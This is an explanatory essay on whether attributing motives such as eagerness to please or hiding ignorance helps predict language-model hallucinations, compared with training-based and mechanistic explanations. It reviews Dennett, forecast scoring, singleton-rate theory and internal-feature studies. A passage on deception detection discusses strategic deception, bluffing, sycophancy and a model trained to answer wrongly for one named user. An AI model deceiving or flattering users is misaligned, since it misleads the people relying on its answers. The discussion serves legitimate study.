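# When attributing motives to language model errors improves prediction and when it misleads

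## Explaining an error by motive, by training or by mechanism

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of their answers to ordinary questions are right, but some are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but either false or unsupported.

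Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a peer-reviewed study of how removing hedgerows affects barn owls in eastern England. The chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist, giving two authors, a year, a title, a page range and the name of a real journal.

Many people would explain a chatbot's made-up reference by a motive. They might say that it was eager to please, so it supplied a study when somebody asked for one, or that it was hiding its ignorance, because a fake reference looked better than none. A motive explanation attributes the error to something the speaker thinks the model wants, here either approval or the appearance of competence.

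A training explanation starts from how the model was made. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In the pretraining text, references very often follow requests for a study, so the model easily learns their format, but any particular article on barn owls may appear twice or never. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by collecting people's ratings of answers and adjusting the weights towards the answers they liked. If raters preferred a complete-looking reply to "I don't know", the finished model will give more complete-looking replies, whether or not it has a motive.

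A mechanistic explanation describes what happens inside the model as it writes. Some internal signals may have represented the topic and others the format of a reference, together making a surname the most likely next word. Another signal that could have led to abstention (declining to answer) may have been too weak to do so. Because this kind of explanation names parts of the model, a researcher can test it by altering them.

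The explanations by motive, training and mechanism all fit the barn-owl answer, so fitting it is not strong evidence for any of them. They lead to different predictions about what the model will do if the user asks about penicillin, which has a huge literature, if the user adds that "there is no such study" would be an equally welcome reply, or if a researcher turns one of the internal signals up or down.

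People tend to think of motives first. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people infer intentions from very slight cues. In one classic animation, viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of geometric figures. Fluent conversation is a far stronger cue. Specialists have the same habit. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and increasingly so. They consider these terms often useful but possibly constraining. How easily a motive comes to mind is therefore poor evidence for it, though not evidence against it.

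### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, a person uses the machine's material state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought this hopeless in practice except for breakdowns, such as when the computer isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the person ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will follow its program. From the intentional stance, the person credits the machine with information and goals and predicts that it will make the most reasonable move given both. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was manageable for the best chess programs of 1971.

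In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the full method for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett illustrates the design stance with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when the clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

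Explaining a model's errors by motive takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Training explanations fit his design stance reasonably well, if the training process counts as the designer. Dennett allows for this, since he applies the design stance to kidneys and stamens, which no engineer designed. Mechanistic explanations are harder to classify. A strict physical-stance account of a chatbot would follow currents through chips, which nobody attempts. Researchers who trace signals inside a model describe its parts by what they do, which in Dennett's scheme is still the design stance, applied in finer detail.

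Errors are difficult to handle from the intentional stance. Dennett held in 1971 that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, and that intentional predictions fail wherever the design has a weakness or a lapse. On this view, the intentional stance can predict the false reference only if the reference isn't a lapse. Under a motive explanation, it is a means to approval, even though it is a bad report about owls. Dennett also noticed that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the system knew or wanted, and only much later question its rationality. Somebody who expected a truthful answer and received a fake one can keep treating the model as rational by deciding that its goal was approval rather than truth. That may be correct, but it is only a guess until somebody tests the new goal.

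Dennett's example of a worthless attribution is a lectern. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett rejects the attribution because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Saying after the event that a language model gave a false reference because "it wanted to please" may be worthless for the same reason, unless that motive would have helped someone predict the model's behaviour beforehand.

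Dennett held that the only way to confirm that a system has beliefs is to see how well attributing them predicts what it does. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) ties this to a general account of what makes a pattern real. Dennett printed frames of 900 dots in which five black bars showed through varying amounts of random noise. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing it as bars ten dots wide and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as the exceptions are few. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

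The same paper recasts compression as betting. Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown uses a complicated pattern and allows for 5% errors. Both get rich, and Jones can place more bets because he calculates less. Dennett contrasts them with astrologers, who have got rich by selling their patterns but not by betting on them. He ranks physical predictions as the most accurate, followed by design predictions and then intentional ones, and adds that each step towards accuracy requires more computation and reduces portability. A motive explanation could therefore be useful despite being cruder than its rivals, and a user with no access to the weights or the training data can still apply it.

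Dennett makes two further points that bear on language models. First, the intentional stance is better for coarse predictions than for fine ones. We can use it to predict which side a politician will take, but not the words of the speech. If we attribute a wish to please to a model, we might predict that its answer will lean towards the user's opinion, but we could never predict which two surnames will appear on a fake article. Second, rival interpreters of the same person may each predict correctly in some of the cases where they disagree, with no pattern to who is right, so one striking success is weak evidence for an interpretation.

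The same person can take different stances at different times. In Dennett's example, someone takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. With language models people switch stances faster, and a single explanation often has to mix them. To steer a conversation with a flattering chatbot, it helps to think of it as detecting the user's attitude and adopting it. To remove the flattery, a developer has to think about ratings and training. Explaining why the flattery appears with one phrasing and not another will probably require both. The danger is switching stances without noticing. The blog post *Making the "stance" explicit* gives an example drawn from the researcher Alex Turner. Training that favours highly rewarded behaviour does not by itself show that the trained system has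 reward as its goal, or has any goal. The claim that a model wants to please therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that raters rewarded pleasing answers, which is a fact about the model's design.

### What the two motives commit their holders to

Calling a model "eager to please" implies that its errors change with what the user wants. One can test this by asking the same question and varying only the wish the user reveals. If the description is right, the answers should follow the wish even when that makes them false, including on questions the model answers correctly when the user reveals no wish. If the errors stay the same, the motive doesn't help predict them. The barn-owl request can't test this because everyone who asks for a study wants one, so the wish doesn't vary.

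Explaining an error as "covering ignorance" requires stronger assumptions. The model must in some way detect that it lacks the fact, answer anyway, and do so because hiding the gap is rewarded. It should therefore hide the gap less often when wrong answers are penalized more or an honest "I don't know" is rewarded more. The usual comparison is with exam candidates who guess when a test has no penalty for wrong answers. Each assumption can fail separately. A model with no internal trace of its ignorance is not covering anything. If there is a clear trace but the model's answers don't change with the stated payoffs, the error looks more like a malfunction than concealment.

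Even when errors follow the user's wishes, a trained habit could explain them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the distinction with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They would test this by watching whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is visibly sceptical, in which case it was probably following a conditioned response. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would play differently against an opponent with different beliefs. At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which is more plausibly reacting to the name than trying to make Alice believe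 anything.

The same reasoning separates "trained to please" from "eager to please". A habit learned from ratings should appear where the cues resemble those in training, even when flattery no longer gains anything. An agent that wanted approval should find new ways to get it when the old ones stop working. In situations like those in training, both explanations predict the same behavior, and the motive is at best a convenient shorthand for the training history.

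The common names for false answers differ mainly in how much they presuppose. Hallucination presupposes nothing about the model's internals. Confabulation is a hallucination that fills in for a fact the model lacks. Bluffing is answering despite rating oneself likely to be wrong, because one expects answering to be rewarded; the answer may still be right. Lying is stating what one believes to be false. Smith and colleagues separate lying from strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and they distinguish both from simple error and hallucination. Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user believes or wants to hear that makes answers less accurate. It is not the main concern of Smith and colleagues, partly because developers can measure it from behaviour alone.

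The barn-owl reference could be any of these. The text would be the same in every case, so we could tell them apart only by examining the model's behaviour under other conditions or its internal state.

### What counts as predicting better

Fitting the errors already collected is weak evidence for an explanation. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that one can require an intentional model of a system to hold up in situations unlike those it was built on, and it is fair to require the same of training and mechanistic explanations. All three should be tested by their forecasts for new questions and, preferably, new conditions.

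Forecasts based on an explanation should also beat the base rate, the frequency of the error. If a model invents a reference in nine out of ten requests, a forecaster who always predicts an invented reference is right 90% of the time without understanding why it happens. The most demanding forecasts predict how the errors will change when someone intervenes on the instructions, the training data or an internal signal. An explanation that rests only on a correlation can predict well for a long time, and an intervention is often what makes it fail.

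To illustrate the scoring, suppose two forecasters each estimate the probability that a chatbot will make up a reference in response to each of eight new requests. One thinks the chatbot is eager to please, and gives 0.8 when the user pleads for a source and 0.2 otherwise. The other bases the forecast on the chatbot's training, and gives 0.8 when the topic is obscure and 0.2 otherwise.

| Kind of request (two of each) | References made up | Motive forecast | Training forecast |
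|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure topic, user pleads | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Obscure topic, user neutral | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Well-studied topic, user pleads | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Well-studied topic, user neutral | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

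Lower is better. The training forecaster scores 0.19 and the motive forecaster 0.34. Four of the eight references were fake, so someone who had said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The motive forecaster did worse than a person with no theory at all. (In a real test the base rate would have to come from earlier requests, since nobody knows it in advance.)

The entire gap between the two forecasters comes from one row of the table, the two requests in which a user pleaded for a source on a well-studied topic. Their scores on the other six requests are equal. A test without that kind of request would have shown no difference between them, and with only two such requests, different answers could have reversed the result. The motive forecaster could also have explained all four fake references after the fact, since in each case somebody had asked for a reference and got one.

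### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it maps inputs to outputs directly. As an agent, it has a goal and mostly does whatever best serves that goal. Each description is really a weighted mixture of many candidates, and each mixture assigns a probability to the behaviour actually observed. Write D for the probability under the device mixture and G for the probability under the agent mixture. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

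P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Since each of these probabilities is a product of step-by-step predictions, the formula compares two forecasting records.

Orseau and colleagues used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, through which a triangle moved one cell at a time. A device picks its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, with some allowance for error. There are 24 such contexts and four moves, so there are 4²⁴ possible deterministic devices, more than a hundred trillion. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a best move towards it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate averaged over in the calculation. They report the negative logarithm of each probability, a measure of total surprise, so a lower number means better predictions.

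When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5, where lower is better. Guessing evenly among the four moves would score about 34.7, so attributing a goal predicted the moves worse than guessing did. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored better, 11.3 to 18.2, which gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in its favor. It also scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, so a system can make mistakes and still be best described as an agent.

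On another path, the triangle stayed close to the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted its moves far better than the idea that it wants to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues remark that an onlooker may feel like describing it that way. Similarly, when people say a chatbot wants to please, a simple rule could often predict its behavior better, but we would have to compare the two explanations' predictions to find out.

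In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability penalty for each switch, and its score improved to 30.3. People who explain errors by motive make a similar change when they say that the chatbot wanted to please in one conversation and to look clever in the next. This is legitimate if the explanation is penalized for each switch and still scores better than the alternatives, because without a penalty a list of motives will fit any behavior.

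The scheme has limits for language models. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside, so their comparison leaves out explanations by training. The result also depends on which devices and goals the observer allows. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. This is less of a problem when the aim is to forecast errors, because two people with definite forecasts can compare scores without agreeing on what an agent is.

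Something close to this comparison now exists for language models, for beliefs if not for motives. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 questions to each model about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

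logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β above 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In words, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

For the most capable models, the formula's predictions ranked the actual answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. They stayed accurate for ways of posing the decision, and for whole subject areas, that were not used to fit the formula. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

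So the part of the intentional stance that attributes beliefs passes a demanding test, at least in strong models and for questions with two possible answers. The part that attributes goals remains open, because Smolin and Wilder wrote the payoffs into the prompts and did not try to infer what the models wanted. Attributing beliefs may well be useful even if attributing goals is not. *Making the “stance” explicit* argues this about base models, because saying that such a model "wants" to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to saying that developers trained it to predict.

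### Instruments for looking inside

Testing the premise that a model detects its own ignorance requires a way to describe what happens inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as the text being in French or a name belonging to an athlete.

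Two methods find such directions. A linear probe needs labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from, say, questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that tells the groups apart. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on,

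x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

under pressure to keep nearly all the strengths f at zero for any given text; b is a constant. Researchers then read through the texts that make a given direction active and try to say what it stands for. The label is their interpretation and can be wrong.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, which is all that "the model detects its ignorance" strictly requires, but not that the information influences the answer. Researchers can test for that influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing that direction, and observing the output. If strengthening a supposed "unknown name" feature makes the model decline questions it used to answer, the feature affects whether the model abstains.

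Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well a signal separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group has a higher signal than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a worthless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a confidence signal is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three correct answers and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for three wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The ranking accuracy that Smolin and Wilder report generalises this measure to answers with more than two values.

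AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. Halving all six leaves it at 0.89, although a correct answer now has a reading of 0.45. Calibration concerns whether the values themselves can be trusted, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A signal can rank answers very well and still be badly calibrated.

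## Rare facts and invented details: errors predicted from training data

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Newer models made similar errors. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation "PGGB".

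A wish to please the user doesn't easily explain the wrong answers in the birthday test, since a user who adds "if you know" has made it clear that "I don't know" is acceptable. A wish to hide ignorance fits better, but it would fit a wrong answer to any question, so it doesn't explain why a model gets Kalai's birthday wrong and Einstein's right, or why models that invent dates hardly ever misspell a word. Kalai and colleagues try to derive those differences from the training data.

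### From recognising errors to producing them

Language models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and his co-workers ask whether a model would still produce false statements if every training text were true. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents word for word. But pretraining rewards matching the whole distribution behind the training text, including the parts missing from the sample, and both methods do this badly.

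Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the current form of the theory in their *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For each text x, p(x) is its probability in the source of the training data, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model produces it. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of p̂(x) over the texts in E.

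Now consider a different task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Somebody shuffles a deck in which half the cards are valid texts, drawn from p, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E. The task is to sort them. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the fraction of the deck that it sorts wrongly. Then

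err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny when invalid texts far outnumber valid ones. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the source.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the deck, where each error accounts for 1/(2|E|). To wrongly accept an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the deck. The other kind of sorting mistake is to reject a valid text. If δ is near zero, the model gives all the texts it rejects about as much total probability as the rejected valid texts have in the source. Very little of that probability can go to valid texts, because there are few of them and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

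Suppose, as a made-up example, that the possible texts are birthday claims about 100 people who appear equally often in the source. With 365 possible dates, there are 100 true claims and 36,400 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 20 people, spreads its probability evenly over the year. As a sorter, it accepts the 80 learned claims and rejects everything else. The 20 true claims it wrongly rejects make up a tenth of the deck, so err_iiv is 0.10. The accepted claims have 80% of the probability in both the source and the model, so δ is zero and the bound is 0.197. The actual error rate is 0.199, because a fifth of the model's claims are about the 20 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and nearly all of those claims give a wrong date.

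A second model has learned the same 80 birthdays and never mentions the other 20 people, so it makes no errors. Its δ is 0.2 because it gives all its probability to claims that have only 80% of the probability in the source, and the bound drops to just below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model without errors, but only if the model departs from the distribution of its training text.

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of miscalibration and argue that pretraining keeps it small. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training a flexible enough model should find that improvement. Consistent with this,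 OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

A calibrated base model will state false birthdays even though it has no assistant role, no user to please, no reputation to protect and no reward for answering. A large class of errors should therefore exist before post-training has given the model anything that could pass for a motive. The argument also holds for models that don't predict one word at a time.

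DeepSeek-V3, however, had already been post-trained when it gave those three dates. Post-training can change δ, so the theorem doesn't settle its case. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent details after post-training because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Facts that appear only once

To use the bound, we need to know which claims a model will sort badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, compares two ways of labelling photos of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog". If the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm can learn to predict them for new pets, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Unlike individual birthdays, spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as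 models grow.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. These 200 are singletons, so the singleton rate, sr, is 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement from the source has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. A calibrated base model mentions people about as often as the source does, so roughly a fifth of its birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays were not in its training data, and nearly all of those will be false. This gives the rule in the *Nature* article that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model can be expected to invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

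The exact theorem has some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions, 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 19%. With a million examples it guarantees only 8%, and with the 1,000 above it guarantees nothing, because the third term is bigger than 1. There is also a result in the other direction. A calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to about sr by memorising every answer in its data and guessing at random on the rest, while abstaining as often as the source does.

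In the theory, the errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The singletons, birthdays mentioned only once, serve only to estimate how often such people come up, and a model may memorise them perfectly. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on an answer that was absent from its training data. We can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training has finished, so no amount of computation helps the model predict them.

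This explanation predicts that base models will do well on country capitals, which all appear many times in the training data, and badly on the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and colleagues report that models rarely get capitals wrong. A wish to please wouldn't explain this difference, since users want an answer just as much in both cases. If we attributed the errors to a wish to hide ignorance, we would expect them wherever the model is ignorant, but we would need to know what was in the training data to tell where that is. The motive therefore doesn't help us predict which topics the model will get wrong, though it might still help us predict whether it will answer or abstain.

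Invented references, like the barn-owl article, are a harder case for the theory. Researchers advertise their work, so a real article usually appears on several web pages, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. The theorem allows this because it sets a minimum error rate but no maximum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network represents publications, which is less reliable than a database of titles. That may be right, but they offer no measurement to support it, and anyone relying on singleton rates alone would have predicted few invented references.

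Kalai and colleagues have better evidence of bad representation in another example. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The fact is neither rare nor arbitrary, but the model receives the word in chunks, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

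### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each word based on how often it followed the previous word in training. The training data consisted of film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the researchers varied how often the facts recurred. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to about 50%. Bigram models have no plausible wish to please, so this result suggests that the rate of false statements can follow the singleton rate without any motive.

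The slope of one half is lower than a perfectly calibrated model would show, but miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns tried to estimate exact coefficients, but these varied with the type of model, its size and the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. Forecasters can therefore expect more invented details when there are more singletons, but nobody can yet reliably say how many more.

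They also intervened. If calibration pushes a model towards invention, then making it overconfident about some facts should reduce invention. They trained small language models on artificial biographies and, towards the end, repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. In one model, T5-Small, inventions fell by about 40% with little change in accuracy on direct questions. In two GPT-2 models late repetition increased invention, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. The theory gave no warning of that reversal. (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the first version of the singleton bound in 2024, reviewed the study for its journal.)

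Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid hallucination. Its errors depend on how much probability it puts on statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If true statements are rare among all possible ones, and nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the birthday example, the second model avoids errors because it never mentions the 20 unknown people. If it were miscalibrated in another way, say by putting all its probability on one date for each of them, it would still be wrong nearly every time. Das and Srivastava also close a gap in the 2024 theorem, whose weakest assumptions gave a guarantee that vanished for very large corpora. Their result shows that more training data alone doesn't prevent hallucination when a model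 makes statements outside that data.

Their proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption for science in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Taken literally, it would rule out discovery, since a model's new statements would almost never be true. But chemistry has regularities that make some untested formulas far more promising than others. The researchers trained models on data with more or fewer once-seen facts and tested them on chemical formulas and DNA changes that postdated the models' original training. More once-seen facts led to more correct new predictions. So the singleton rate predicts how much a model will depart from its data, and the regularity of the subject determines how much of the new material is true. The original forecast still holds for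 birthdays, which have no regularity.

A more practical objection comes from medicine. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes tests in which models had to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and compared it with how often the models invented a code for that concept. Rarer concepts did produce more invented codes, but the correlation was only −0.039. Frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation, so rarity would have been almost no help in predicting which codes the models would invent. These results don't test the theorem, because the models were not base models and a concept's frequency in hospital notes may differ a lot from its code's frequency in the training text.

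Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it is, that no finite corpus covers all knowledge, and that errors in the corpus would keep the error rate above some minimum even with unlimited data. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This is a sound reply to the claim that avoiding hallucination is strictly impossible, though such a program is far from a general assistant.

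Even when its assumptions hold, the theory gives an error rate only for a whole class of questions, so it can't be used to predict which of two obscure people a model will get wrong. Computing the rate also requires access to the training data, which commercial developers seldom release.

### A fictitious star and a fictitious company

The singleton rate doesn't help predict errors about things that never appear in the training data, since they all have a count of zero. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models were more prone to invent answers to some kinds of question about such things than to others. They asked models which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to, and who runs the company Dalete Systems. Neither exists, so the right response is to abstain. One recorded answer to the first question was Scorpius, and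 one to the second was "Golan Vekstein".

Their explanation concerns the relation that a question asks about, such as "is in the constellation" or "has as its chief executive". A relation connects a subject (the star) to an object (the constellation). Inside the model, a list of activations represents each of them. A relation is linear if one fixed recipe turns the representation of any subject into a good approximation of its object's representation:

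ô = W s + b

Here s is the subject's representation, ô is the predicted representation of the object, and the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in that relation. Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three quarters of a set of real examples, taking subjects from a middle layer of the network and objects from a late one. On the remaining quarter they computed

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

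where o is the true object's representation. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so Δcos measures how much closer the recipe gets to the right object than the unaltered subject does. In their examples, the relation between stars and constellations scores 0.92 and that between companies and chief executives 0.62.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy for the model to produce an answer of the right type. For example, the linear map takes any name that sounds like a star's to the region where constellations are represented, whether or not the star exists. When the relation is less linear, the model lacks this easy method and is more likely to abstain.

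To test this, the researchers built SyntHal, a set of questions about 15 relations, with 200 made-up subjects for each. The relations include a landmark's country, a person's father, instrument or university, and a superhero's secret identity. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found no likely real match for 2,995 of the 3,000 subjects. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as a specific answer or an abstention, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 randomly checked replies. The researchers then correlated each relation's Δcos with its rate of invented answers, and repeated the test under different instructions.

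| Model | Correlation with Δcos | Invented, told to reply in a short phrase | Invented, no instruction | Invented, told to answer only if it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | .66 | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .58 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | .84 | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .60 | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The correlations are for the short-phrase instruction and correspond to between about a third and 70% of the variation among relations, which is a lot for a number computed from real facts without using any of the invented answers. They stayed positive when Lu and colleagues left out any one relation, and when they controlled for question length and for how much the made-up names sounded like real ones. For two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion weights, the correlations were .90 and .58.

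On questions about real subjects, models that gave an answer were more often right when the relation was more linear, and their wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as an actual country instead of a nonexistent one. The same linear structure may help a model learn real constellations and also lead it to invent one for Bolo-03459.

This evidence is correlational and covers 15 relations, mostly in models of 7 to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Nobody altered the linear structure to see whether invention changed, as researchers have done with the known-entity features that respond to familiar names. Δcos is also a poor guide to the overall level of invention, which depended heavily on the instructions. When Lu and colleagues told the models to answer only if they knew, and otherwise to write "I don't know", invention almost vanished. Attributing either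 motive to the models could have predicted that drop, because the instruction made abstaining both welcome and respectable, but so could assuming a trained habit of following instructions. In the birthday test, a similar condition did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from inventing answers, perhaps because Kalai is a real person who appears in the training data, or because the question didn't specify what to write instead.

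The difference between the star and the company is harder to predict from motives. Eagerness to please predicts equal rates of invention, because someone who asks about Bolo-03459 wants an answer just as much as someone who asks about Dalete Systems. A desire to hide ignorance also predicts equal rates, since the model is equally ignorant of both, unless we add the assumption that a skilled bluffer prefers bluffs that might succeed. It then predicts more invention for the star, because there are only 88 constellations, while a chief executive could have almost any name, so a guess at the star's constellation has a better chance of looking right.

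One of the study's controls makes this version of the bluffing account a serious rival. Relations with few possible answers also tend to be more linear. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of different answers to each kind of question, adding Δcos raised the explained variation only from 61% to 65%, and its contribution was no longer statistically significant (p = .09). With so few relations, we can't tell from the data whether models invent constellations because the relation is linear or because there are few constellations to choose from. But having few possible answers could make invention more likely without any bluffing, by concentrating the model's probability on a few candidates. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, showed the same pattern, with a correlation of .81.

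## Unfamiliar names: the internal features that decide whether a model answers

The models that Lu and colleagues tested were equally unfamiliar with the star Bolo-03459 and the company Dalete Systems, because neither exists. Most names in real questions are familiar to some degree. In several models, researchers have found internal features that respond to this familiarity and affect whether the model answers or abstains. A mechanistic explanation based on these features can make forecasts about individual names, which the singleton rate can't.

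### A refusal that is on by default

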